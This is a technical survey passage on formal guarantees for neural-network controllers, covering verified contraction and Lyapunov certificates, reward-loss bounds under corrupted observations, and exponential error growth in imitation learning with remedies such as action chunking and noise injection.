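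*Bound propagation* avoids the grid by computing, layer by layer, a range that contains a network's output for every input in a box. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) used a verifier based on this idea to obtain the first formally verified contraction metric for a system with a neural controller that observes the full state. The system was a pendulum. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) also verified contraction for a pendulum by dividing the region into pieces, and it included the check in training.

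Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov applied the method to a much larger system in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (March 2026). They trained a controller and a metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables, and verified them for positions within 10 m of the centre in each direction, velocities up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Training and verification together took under 11 minutes on a desktop computer.

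Two ideas made this possible. The first was to rearrange the contraction condition so that bound propagation loses less information. It loses information because, like the simple box method discussed earlier, it treats each appearance of a variable as if it could take a different value. In a small example with one variable, the usual form of the condition gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove the condition, while the rearranged form gave −5 to 0, which is just narrow enough.

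The second concerned the final test, which has to cover every possible ten-by-ten matrix within the ranges that bound propagation gives for its 100 entries. Checking all combinations of extreme values would take more than 10³⁰ tests, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the number to 1,024.

### Verified Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V concerns a single resting point, so it is easier to verify than a contraction metric, but it does not by itself bound drift from a moving trajectory. It also provides a *certified region of attraction*, a set of states from which the proof guarantees that the agent returns to its target. This set has the form V ≤ c and must lie within the verified region. Because V falls at every step, the state cannot leave the set once it is inside.

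In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained small neural controllers for an inverted pendulum and for a car following a circle. For the Lyapunov function V, they compared ordinary networks, a plain quadratic function and networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the target. With this guarantee, the verifier only had to prove that V falls, which it did by mixed-integer programming, an exact form of optimisation. It then extended the verified region ring by ring until a proof failed.

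On the pendulum, the best type of network gave an average certified area of 821 (angle in radians times angular speed in radians per second), compared with 324 for the quadratic function. These areas are less impressive than they look because the motor can exert about eight times the torque that gravity can, which makes almost any state recoverable. The initial region also runs from −12 to 12 radians, nearly four full turns, so it contains the same physical positions several times. For the car, the quadratic function did better than every network, averaging 56 compared with 24 for the best network.

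The two proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where V falls too slowly for the solver to confirm the decrease numerically. They also assume error-free actions. To get a drift level such as bε/a, one would still have to prove how far V falls at each step and how much an action error can raise it.

| System | State variables | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum, no controller (Preciado) | 2 | Contraction, angle and speed within ±1 |
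| Inverted pendulum (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | 2 | Lyapunov decrease, average area 821 |
| Car on a circle (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | 2 | Lyapunov decrease, average area 56 |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Contraction, positions within ±10 m |
| Rope (Sharma and colleagues) | 22 | Sampled points only |

Other recent work also concerns small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used an exact solver to verify a controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. That system has three state variables. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions, while exact solvers have trouble with large problems. Lyapunov proofs have nevertheless become a standard test for verification software. *The 6th International Verification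 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes one for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

### A known model and a limited region

That competition problem replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof about the network applies to the real quadrotor only if the proof has enough margin to allow for the approximation error.

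Preciado calculates how much margin is enough. Let η be the amount by which the contraction condition holds with room to spare, δ₀ the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change, and δ₁ the largest error in the slope of that prediction. The proof carries over to the real system if

η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁

where μ₁ measures how quickly the metric varies between states and b is the largest factor m_max. In one test on the polynomial system, this allowed a δ₀ of about 0.003 and a δ₁ of about 0.003. Contraction still held at every sampled point when the errors were four times as large, so the formula is cautious.

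A model's slope error is harder to control than its prediction error. If a model differs from reality by 0.001 sin(1000x), its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope can be wrong by 1. A contraction proof may therefore not apply to a real robot even when the model predicts test data well.

The proofs also hold only inside their regions, and an agent can leave a contraction region even though distances shrink within it. Preciado's polynomial system leaves its region from one corner of its box. The whole path between two trajectories must stay inside the region, not just the trajectories themselves, because the proof relies on that entire path shrinking.

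For a quadrotor, the recovery guarantee can cover only a small set of starting states. Harapanahalli and colleagues guaranteed a contraction rate of 0.1 and a condition number of at most 50, so the metric can distort distances by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. If the quadrotor should hover at the centre of the region, the nearest boundary is the roll or pitch limit, at 0.39 radians. The proof adds metres and radians in a single distance, so the simplest calculation in the paper guarantees recovery only for starts within 0.39/7, or about 0.055, which is 5.5 cm if the whole error is in position.

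The same constants limit the action errors. The actions are rates of change of thrust and of the three angles. If the quadrotor starts at the centre, the bound keeps it inside the region as long as the combined action error stays below 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.0055. For roll alone, that is about a third of a degree per second. A sharper calculation with the actual metric might allow more, and the simulated quadrotor did much better. Starting from 100 random states across the region, it sometimes left the region but came back and followed its path. The proof does not limit the size of the actions, but real motors have limits, and a saturated motor cannot deliver the correction the proof relies on.

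### Tasks without a trajectory to return to

Walking does not meet these conditions, even with a perfect model and an unlimited region. Suppose a policy keeps Ant trotting and chooses its actions from the current state alone. Two copies that start half a stride apart go through the same cycle of leg positions, but one stays half a stride behind the other, so the distance between them does not shrink to zero.

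No choice of metric can change this. As Tsukamoto and colleagues note, if a system contracts and its equations do not change with time, all its trajectories converge to a resting point. An Ant whose joint movements contracted would therefore stop moving. Its position on the floor is also a problem, because a policy that cannot observe it will not bring the Ant back after a push moves it a metre to the left.

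A policy can correct timing errors if it follows a clock-based reference, such as a recorded gait that specifies where each leg should be at each moment. A robot that has fallen behind can then catch up, and the closed loop can contract towards the moving reference. Another option is *transverse contraction*, which requires differences between trajectories to shrink only across the direction of motion and lets differences along it persist. A robot with this property returns to its gait after a stumble but may remain half a stride late.

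## Bounds on lost reward from per-state policy differences

A robot that ends up half a stride late may still earn the same reward as one that is on time. If only reward matters, we can try to bound the lost reward directly, without bounding the drift. The theorems that do this require no stability condition and hold even when drift grows very quickly. For policies that control motors, however, their bounds are usually larger than the maximum possible loss.

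### The first disagreement

Suppose two policies choose different actions with probability at most p at each step. Let two copies of the agent start in the same state, one following each policy, and let every chance event in the environment turn out the same way for both. The copies visit the same states and earn the same rewards at least until they first choose different actions, and the probability that this happens within the first t steps is at most tp.

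If rewards lie between 0 and 1, separated copies can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected loss over T steps is therefore at most

p + 2p + … + Tp = pT(T + 1)/2

Mathematicians call this a *coupling argument*, because it runs two random processes on the same chance events. With p = 0.001, the bound on lost reward is about 5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and about 500 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

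*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of this kind for *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions. In this bound, p is averaged over the states that the expert visits. The mistakes behind that average may all come early in the run, when they can do the most damage, so the bound is T²p instead of about half that.

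The loss can be this large on some tasks. If a walking robot falls at its first mistake and cannot get up, it loses all the remaining reward. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports a stronger result, proved by Rajaraman and colleagues in 2020. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns from N expert runs has a loss proportional to |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate, so a better algorithm could not remove the T² factor in general.

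The proof doesn't use the dynamics f. It assumes that after the first disagreement the agent loses all the reward it still could, so exponential drift cannot make the bound any worse. But this assumption also treats an easily corrected mistake as being as bad as a fall. If we knew that a single mistake never reduced the total reward by more than k, the loss would be at most kTp. With k = 5, the bound for 1,000 steps would drop from 500 to 5. However, finding k requires knowing how well the policy recovers from mistakes in its environment, which depends on f.

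### The theorem for disturbed observations

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this type for agents with faulty observations. In their state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), an adversary picks each reading o from the set B(x) allowed in state x, and the agent draws its action from the distribution π(·|o). For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's actions are the readings and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

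Corrupting a policy's observations can eliminate all of its reward. Consider an example with three states where, in each state, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100. An adversary that can show the policy any state in place of the true one can make it choose wrongly every time, reducing its value to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and picks either action with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the adversary.

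Let V(x) be the expected discounted reward from state x with correct readings, Ṽ(x) the same quantity under the worst adversary, and R_max the largest absolute reward. Theorem 5 of the paper is

max over x of [V(x) − Ṽ(x)] ≤ α × max over x and o in B(x) of D(π(·|x), π(·|o))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

Here D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. It is also the smallest probability of disagreement over all couplings of the two distributions, so it can be used in place of p.

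The bound follows, with a slightly different constant, from the *performance difference lemma*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Let Q(x, u) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action u in state x and follows π with correct readings from then on. The *advantage* A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x) is what that one action gains or loses. For any other policy π′, the lemma gives

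J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(x, u)] / (1 − γ)

where J is a policy's expected discounted reward. The average runs over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions that π′ takes there. The proof hands control back to π after one step, then after two, and so on, and adds up the differences, much as the earlier drift bound added up runs that differed by a single action error.

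Now let π′ be the policy that results from the adversary's readings. Discounted reward always lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so the choice of one action can change Q by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). If the distribution over actions changes by D, the expected Q changes by at most D times that range. Dividing by 1 − γ, as the lemma requires, gives

loss ≤ 2R_max D / (1 − γ)²

with D at its largest value over all states. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) counts the steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. Together they correspond to the T² of the coupling argument.

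Zhang and colleagues took another route, through a theorem that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The lemma averages over the perturbed agent's states, which nobody knows in advance. Achiam and colleagues average over the nominal agent's states and add a term for the difference. Applied to the adversary, their theorem splits the bound into two parts:

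- 2R_max D/(1 − γ) for the reward that different actions earn in the nominal agent's states
- 2γR_max D/(1 − γ)² for the reward lost by visiting different states

The two parts add up to the constant above, not to α. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the discrepancy to a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that Zhang and colleagues left out of the first part. At γ = 0.99, the correct constant is 20,000 R_max and α is 19,802 R_max.

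The gap is only 1%, but it makes the printed theorem false. In one counterexample, an agent earns 1 per step until its first mistake and −1 per step from then on, and an adversary can cause a mistake with probability 0.00001 per step. The expected loss is 0.1998, above the printed theorem's bound of 0.1980.

At this discount factor, the second part makes up 99% of the bound. Almost all of the loss the bound allows therefore comes from the states the agent might reach, and the proof uses no assumptions about those states.

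### How small the distance has to be

At γ = 0.99, every policy's value lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no adversary can reduce the agent's value by more than 200 R_max. Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound than this only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.0101. With the corrected constant, the threshold is exactly 1 − γ. The bound is then informative only if the agent chooses differently less than once every 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Here that is 100 steps, which is roughly how far ahead its rewards still count.

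Applying the coupling argument directly gives a better bound for larger distances. With discounting, it becomes

loss ≤ 2R_max D / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γD)]

which never exceeds the largest possible loss. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1:

| Total variation distance D | Theorem 5 with the corrected constant | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
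| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |

Even the coupling bound permits half of the largest possible loss at a distance of 0.01.

To see what such a distance means for a motor, consider a policy that draws each action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean, and σ is the standard deviation. If a wrong reading shifts the mean by d, the distance is

D = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≈ d/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 d/σ

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation holds for small shifts. A distance of 0.0101 corresponds to a shift of about 2.5% of the standard deviation. If the car with the faulty heading sensor drew its steering commands with a standard deviation of one degree per second, the mean could shift by 0.025 degrees per second before the theorem became useless. The sensor fault shifts it by 0.5, which is 20 times too much.

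Zhang and colleagues' lemma for normal distributions has twice this constant, √(2/π) instead of 1/√(2π), because its proof omits the factor of ½ in the definition of D. Their formula would give two normal distributions very far apart a distance of 2, but a difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1. Their proof of Theorem 5 does include the ½, so combining the two results would give an allowed shift in the mean of only 1.3% of σ. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses the correct constant.

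### Policies without randomness

Engineers often remove the randomness after training and use the mean as the action. Andam and colleagues, for instance, report the scores of deterministic policies. As σ shrinks towards zero, the distance between two normal distributions with different means rises to 1. For deterministic policies it is exactly 1 whenever the actions differ at all, because the event "the action equals u" has probability 1 under one policy and 0 under the other. Theorem 5 therefore gives the same useless bound whether a steering command is wrong by a millionth of a degree or turns in the opposite direction.

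For a fixed set of actions, such as the buttons of a video game, the distance can be exactly zero. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*. If no allowed reading changes the chosen action at any state, the agent loses no reward. Unlike the earlier argument about following the original path, this one also holds in random environments, since it concerns expected reward. Their network's action scores can never change by more than the reading does, so half the gap between the two highest scores is a certified radius that takes no search to compute. But the condition must hold at every state, because a single state where the action can change raises the maximum distance to 1.

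### Value functions that change gradually

For continuous actions, a useful bound has to take account of how far apart the actions are. One way is to assume that nearby states have similar values. Take deterministic dynamics, and let the reward change by at most M_x per unit change in the state and M_u per unit change in the action. If two undisturbed runs start a distance s apart, the recursion from earlier keeps them within Gᵗs of each other after t steps, where G = L_x + L_u L_p. Their rewards at that step differ by at most (M_x + M_u L_p)Gᵗs. Adding up the discounted differences shows that V has the Lipschitz constant

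L_V = (M_x + M_u L_p) / (1 − γG), provided that γ(L_x + L_u L_p) < 1

An action deviation of at most ε changes the immediate reward by at most M_u ε and the next state by at most L_u ε. By the performance difference lemma,

loss ≤ (M_u + γL_V L_u) ε / (1 − γ)

This bound is proportional to the action deviation and applies to deterministic policies. It still holds with a little growth, because discounting shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the growth factor G can be as large as 1.01.

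The condition has the same weakness as the recursion it comes from. For the scalar system with the policy u = −0.6x, G is 1.7 and the condition fails. If we instead use the closed loop's true factor of 0.5 and set the reward to −|x|, L_V is 1.98, and action errors of up to 0.01 cause a loss of at most 1.96. An agent that starts at zero loses exactly that much if every error is 0.01 in the same direction. With the state limited to values between −1 and 1, the corrected Theorem 5 bounds the loss only by 20,000.

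### When small errors stop having small effects

In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) study what happens when drift grows faster than the discount factor shrinks rewards. Instead of G, they use the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, the average exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate. Because λ describes the closed loop, it reflects whether the policy's correction reduces or increases that separation.

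If λ is below −ln γ, the return is Lipschitz in the starting state. At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 0.01005, or growth of about 1% per step. At γ = 0.9 it allows growth of about 11% per step, because discounting future rewards more heavily reduces the effect of drift. The proof sums the same kind of series as before. Wang and colleagues print the wrong sum, but their conclusion holds with the correct factor, 1/(1 − γe^λ).

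Above the threshold, the sum no longer converges, and a different argument takes over. A difference of δ between two starting states needs about ln(1/δ)/λ steps to grow to the size of the whole state space. By then, discounting has reduced the value of all later rewards by a factor of δ^q, where

q = −ln γ / λ

The loss is therefore at most proportional to δ^q, a property known as *Hölder continuity*. When q is below 1, the bound falls more slowly than δ. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, q is about 0.1, so making δ a thousand times smaller only halves the bound.

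Wang and colleagues use a simple system to show that the exponent cannot be improved in general. The state x is multiplied by θ at each step until it reaches 1 or −1, where it stays, and the cost at each step is |x|. With θ = 1.1 and discount factor γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is at most 100. It is zero when the state starts at zero, at least 23 when it starts a millionth away, and at least 11 when it starts a billionth away.

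Above the threshold, the return can be rough only if the reward differs between the diverging trajectories. If the reward is the same everywhere, the return stays smooth however fast trajectories separate, just as Ant loses no reward by drifting sideways.

The same exponent, q, applies to changes in the policy's parameters. This is a problem for training when q is below 1, because most algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the return, and that slope may not exist. Wang and colleagues tested randomly initialised neural policies in three simulators. For a pendulum, the estimated exponent was about 0.99, consistent with a smooth return. For Acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, it was about 0.43 at γ = 0.9. The return of Hopper, a one-legged robot, was almost a straight line over a small range of parameters at γ = 0.8 but jagged at γ = 0.99.

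These curves came from runs of 1,000 steps. As Wang and colleagues note, a finite run with differentiable dynamics always has a smooth return, so strictly speaking the jagged plots show a return that is extremely steep but still smooth. The plots also come from untrained policies, and training may produce closed loops in which errors grow less.

Theorem 5 also holds for chaotic systems. For a Gaussian policy with fixed σ, it bounds the change in return by about 8,000 R_max d/σ, whatever the dynamics. The random actions already scatter the nominal agent's trajectories, so a small shift in the mean action has little effect on the average return. As σ approaches zero, the bound grows to infinity, so the theorem is consistent with the roughness that Wang and colleagues found.

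### A penalty for training

Theorem 5 has been more useful as a reason to train policies differently than as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for the largest change in the action distribution that an allowed change in the state reading can cause. For Gaussian policies, the penalty is the squared shift of the mean divided by the variance. For deterministic policies, it is the distance between the actions chosen from the original and changed readings. For game policies, it applies when another action's score comes too close to the chosen action's. They sum the penalty over sampled states and choose its weight by trial and error, so the method does not use the huge constant α. Agents trained this way kept more of their reward under attack in most tests.

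The penalty reduces action deviation, which helps in any closed loop. But it weights a deviation the same beside a cliff as on open ground, because the theorem behind it does not depend on where an action leads.

Long horizons are a problem for the original bound because its constant goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a bound on average reward per step that, unlike the original, depends on the dynamics, through the eigenvalues λ_i of the policy's state transition matrix. Its sensitivity factor is the largest value of (1 − λ_i)^(−1/2), excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every such matrix has. If the largest remaining eigenvalue is 0.5, the factor is 1.4. If it is 0.9999, so that the starting state still affects where the agent is likely to be thousands of steps later, the factor is 100.

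Pedley and colleagues combined Theorem 5 with a Lipschitz constant for the policy network to bound the lost reward in terms of the allowed sensor error. They estimated that constant by multiplying the sizes of the network's layers, and proved that *pruning*, which sets some weights to zero, never increases the estimate. On three simulated robots, moderate pruning improved robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the normal reward.

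The title, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, is nevertheless too strong, because a lower upper bound does not imply a smaller loss. Suppose two units in a network both copy the sensor reading and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so sensor errors have no effect. Pruning either output connection lets sensor errors reach the output. The true Lipschitz constant rises from 0 to 1, while the estimate falls from 2 to 1.4.

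Andam and colleagues replaced the maximum distance over all states with an average over the states the nominal agent visits, so a large distance at a state the agent never reaches no longer loosens the bound. For a deterministic game policy, the average distance is the discounted share of visits at which some allowed reading could change the action. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative if that share is below 1%.

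They also adjusted the penalty's weight automatically during training, raising it whenever the bound exceeded a chosen fraction of the agent's normal return. With the theoretical constant, even an agent that earns the maximum reward at every step needs an average distance of at most 0.001, or a shift of about 0.25% of σ, to limit the loss to 20%. In practice, they estimated the largest reward from recent runs and rescaled the penalty's gradient to keep it from overwhelming the rest of training, so the trained agents come without a guarantee. Compared with a fixed weight, the method raised the lowest return under attack from 401 to 3,866 on a simulated two-legged walker and from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. On Hopper, it lowered that return from 1,129 to 1,074.

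## Proofs that small action error can still produce exponential drift

A policy can have a tight certificate at every state and still let drift grow exponentially. Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) from earlier, with the badly trained policy u = 0.6x, and a sensor that can be wrong by up to 0.01. The action is then never wrong by more than 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, whatever the state. But the closed loop multiplies existing drift by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at each step. If the agent starts at zero and every reading is 0.01 too high, its drift after 50 steps is

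0.006 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 7

and after 100 steps it is about 830. With correct readings the agent would have stayed at zero.

### Where the error has to be small

Action error affects drift very differently depending on whether it is small at every state, only along the nominal trajectory, or on average over the training data.

If the action deviation is at most ε at every state and the nominal loop is incrementally stable, the earlier bound Cε/(1 − ρ) applies. It does not apply to the example above, because the nominal loop there is unstable. For an incrementally stable loop, the deviation only has to be small near the nominal trajectory. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a lemma to this effect from earlier work by Pfrommer and others. If the deviation is at most (1 − ρ)r/C at every state within a distance r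 of the nominal one, the drift never exceeds r.

The proof goes step by step. Both runs start in the same state. If the drift has been at most r so far, the agent chose all its actions at states where the limit on the deviation holds. Incremental stability then keeps the drift at the next step within

C/(1 − ρ) × (1 − ρ)r/C = r

so there is no step at which the agent could first get further away than r. With C = 2, ρ = 0.95 and r = 0.4, the deviation may be as large as 0.01.

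An error that is small only on the nominal trajectory gives no such protection. Suppose an expert controls the same system with u = 0, starting at x = 0, and a learner copies the expert with u = 0.6x + 0.006. The learner is wrong by 0.006 at zero, the only state in the expert's run. If it were wrong by 0.006 everywhere, the drift would stay below 0.012, because the expert's loop halves drift at every step. But the learner's error grows to 0.066 at x = 0.1 and 0.606 at x = 1. Its closed loop is the same as in the opening example, and it also drifts by about 7 in 50 steps.

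*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds drift using only the policy's error on the expert's trajectory. The bound multiplies that error by (L_a/β)(exp(βt) − 1), where L_a and β are constants, so it grows exponentially with time, like the Grönwall bound.

A small average error is an even weaker guarantee. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study policies that choose from a finite list of representative actions, as many large robot models do. They construct a stable system with a Lipschitz expert and a list fitted to the expert's data. Replacing the expert's actions with those on the list causes an arbitrarily small average error on the expert's own runs, yet the resulting policy loses a fixed amount of reward per step, even with unlimited data. Dividing each action's range into equal bins avoids the problem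 in this example, because the rounding error is then small for every action and therefore at every state.

### An exponential lower bound for imitation

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for smooth policies, no learning algorithm given only demonstrations can always choose a policy that behaves well away from the expert's path.

In this setting, a deterministic expert provides n runs of T steps. The learner sees every state and action in those runs, but it doesn't know the dynamics and can't try out actions or ask the expert for more runs. Its training error is the typical size of its action error at the expert's states, added up over the run. Its execution error is the extra cost it incurs when it controls the system itself. The cost of each step is between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with state and action.

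The other assumptions favour the learner. The dynamics and the expert are smooth, and the dynamics are exponentially incrementally stable, both on their own and with the expert in control. The demonstrations contain no noise. The learner's policy must choose its action from the current state alone, with a mean action that is L-Lipschitz and has curvature of at most M. Any random noise it adds must have the same distribution in every state. Many ordinary neural policies, with or without fixed Gaussian noise, meet these conditions.

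Theorem 1 describes a family of such problems in which an algorithm can reduce the training error to about ε_n = n^(−s/k). The whole numbers k and s set the number of variables and the smoothness of a function that the learner has to estimate. For any algorithm that returns a policy of the permitted kind, some problem in the family leads to an execution error of at least

C₂ × min{1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

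where C₂ depends on neither T nor n. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, although the cap 1/(ML²) eventually stops the growth. Extra data help slowly. If s = 2 and k = 4, ε_n is 1/√n, so the learner needs about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to offset 100 more steps. A companion theorem shows that errors of this size occur with at least a fixed probability, so rare disasters do not account for the average.

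The theorem restricts the policy but not the method that produces it, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded data), even if the algorithm knows the cost function.

### Two systems that need opposite corrections

The proof uses two linear systems with two state variables and two actions each. With one choice of the paper's parameter, they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
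|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁ | −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁ |
| Next x₂ | −0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂ | 0.5x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.25x₁ − 0.375x₂ | 0.9375x₁ − 0.375x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.375x₁ | 0 |

Both systems return to zero when no action is applied. Each system's expert sets x₁ to zero in one step and halves x₂. When applied to the other system, the same expert multiplies x₁ by about 2.19 at every step.

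Suppose all demonstrations of these systems start with x₁ = 0. Both experts then choose u₁ = −0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0, x₁ stays at zero, and x₂ halves at each step. The two systems produce identical data, so the learner cannot determine which one it has to control.

Copying the demonstrated response to x₂ also removes a stabilising effect. In System 1, a positive x₁ pushes x₂ down, and the lower x₂ then pulls x₁ back. Once the policy cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁, only its response to x₁ can keep x₁ small. Close to zero, a smooth policy's response is roughly u₁ = ax₁, where a is a constant. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.9375 in System 2. Drift shrinks only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25 in System 1, and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in System 2, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.156, makes the magnitude of x₁ grow by about 9.4% per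 step in either system, or roughly 7,800-fold in 100 steps.

The loop still needs an initial error to amplify. A linear expert is easy to copy exactly from noise-free data, so Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region, where half the runs start and the expert's action follows an unknown curved function. In those runs, the expert's first action takes the state exactly to zero, but the learner's estimate of the function is off by about ε_n, so its first action leaves a small nonzero x₁. No demonstration contains such a state near zero. The learner could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but it would fail to copy the expert's response to x₂. The cap in Theorem 1 allows for such compromises, which replace exponential growth with a fixed error.

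### Ways around the bound

The argument fails if the learner knows the dynamics. It can then consider only policies that stabilise the actual system, although finding one may take a great deal of computation. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learner's own closed loop is incrementally stable and its policy has the Lipschitz constant L, the execution error is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the training error, whatever the horizon. In the two-system example, neither the experts' stability nor the stability of the uncontrolled dynamics ensures this.

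More varied demonstrations also help. If the expert's states are spread smoothly around the usual path, a smooth policy with a small average error must also have a small error near most of the states the expert visits. The lemma above then limits the drift, so the bound on execution error grows only in proportion to T for a given training error, even if the system would be unstable without the expert.

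The learner can also use a policy that the theorem excludes. Consider x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t), where the learner does not know the sign. A smooth policy cannot stabilise both versions, but a policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x brings the state to zero within two steps. In the worst case, the first action has the wrong sign and multiplies the state's magnitude by 2.2 before the second action brings it to zero. A deterministic policy can do much the same by switching signs as |x| crosses a series of ever smaller thresholds, but such a policy is very jagged near zero.

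Choosing the sign at random at each step works in a weaker sense. The chance that the state is still nonzero halves each time, but a run of wrong guesses makes the state very large. If the initial error is one millionth and the penalty for drift is capped at 1, the expected penalty at any step is at most about five millionths. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in the system they construct, smooth-mean policies with a broad class of state-dependent noise have an error that either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly than the training error as data increase.

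They also trained policies on a four-variable version of System 1 with slightly weaker instability, using 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. With ordinary behaviour cloning, execution error rose during training while error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the stable dynamics kept shrinking their effects. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing its actions in chunks reduced the error further. The experiment confirms that standard training can produce the predicted failure, although the system was designed to cause it.

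Without stable dynamics, none of the changes to the policy is enough in general. Theorem 4 concerns systems that the expert stabilises but that may be unstable without control. The lower bound becomes

C₂ × min{2^T ε_n, 1}

and it holds even for policies that are jagged, random or able to remember the whole run. At that rate, an error of one millionth reaches order one in about 20 steps. The proof needs enough state variables for the horizon, at least 43 for 100 steps. With only one variable, a policy could simply try both signs, as above.

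### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that two common practices in robotics can prevent this growth. One is action chunking, which requires dynamics that are stable without feedback. During a chunk, the actions do not respond to the current drift, so the dynamics have time to shrink it. If the chunk is long enough, the drift shrinks by more than it grows when the policy reacts to what is left.

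The opening example shows how little this may take. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that the dynamics are x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) + u(t). Under that model, the policy u = 0.6x reduces the state to a tenth at each step, so from a state x it plans the actions 0.6x, 0.06x, 0.006x and so on. If the agent executes only the first action before planning again, the real system multiplies drift by 1.1. If it executes two, the drift after the pair is

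0.5 × 1.1x + 0.06x = 0.61x

With the original sensor error of 0.01, the drift now stays below 0.017 instead of reaching 7. Predicting the second action without executing it would not reduce the drift.

The general theorem also allows the learner's model to be wrong, as long as the policy would stabilise that model. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability and Lipschitz constants. With chunks of that length, the squared error of the whole run is at most the squared training error times a constant that doesn't depend on T. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because a chunked policy's action depends on an earlier state instead of the current one.

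The delayed policies that Lazzati and colleagues tested would also work in this example. An agent could plan at every step but execute the second action of the plan it made one step earlier. Its drift would eventually shrink by a factor of 0.6 per step.

Robot arms often have a built-in controller that moves the gripper to a commanded position, which can make the dynamics stable under the policy's commands. Goyal tested in simulators how often this stability holds. It fails for HalfCheetah, where executing actions in chunks severely reduced performance.

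For unstable dynamics, the demonstrations themselves have to change. *Noise injection* randomly perturbs each action before the robot executes it, but records the expert's intended action in the training data. The robot strays a little, so the data include the expert's corrections. In the two-system example, one disturbance that moves x₁ away from zero would be enough to tell the systems apart, because the experts then respond in opposite directions.

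The noise doesn't have to explore every state, because action errors reach the state through the same motors as the injected noise. The directions in which errors grow most are therefore also those in which the noise moves the robot furthest. If the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable and the functions are smooth, the squared error over the run is at most proportional to T times the squared training error, divided by the square of the noise level. Larger noise therefore helps, up to a limit set by the curvature of the policy and dynamics.

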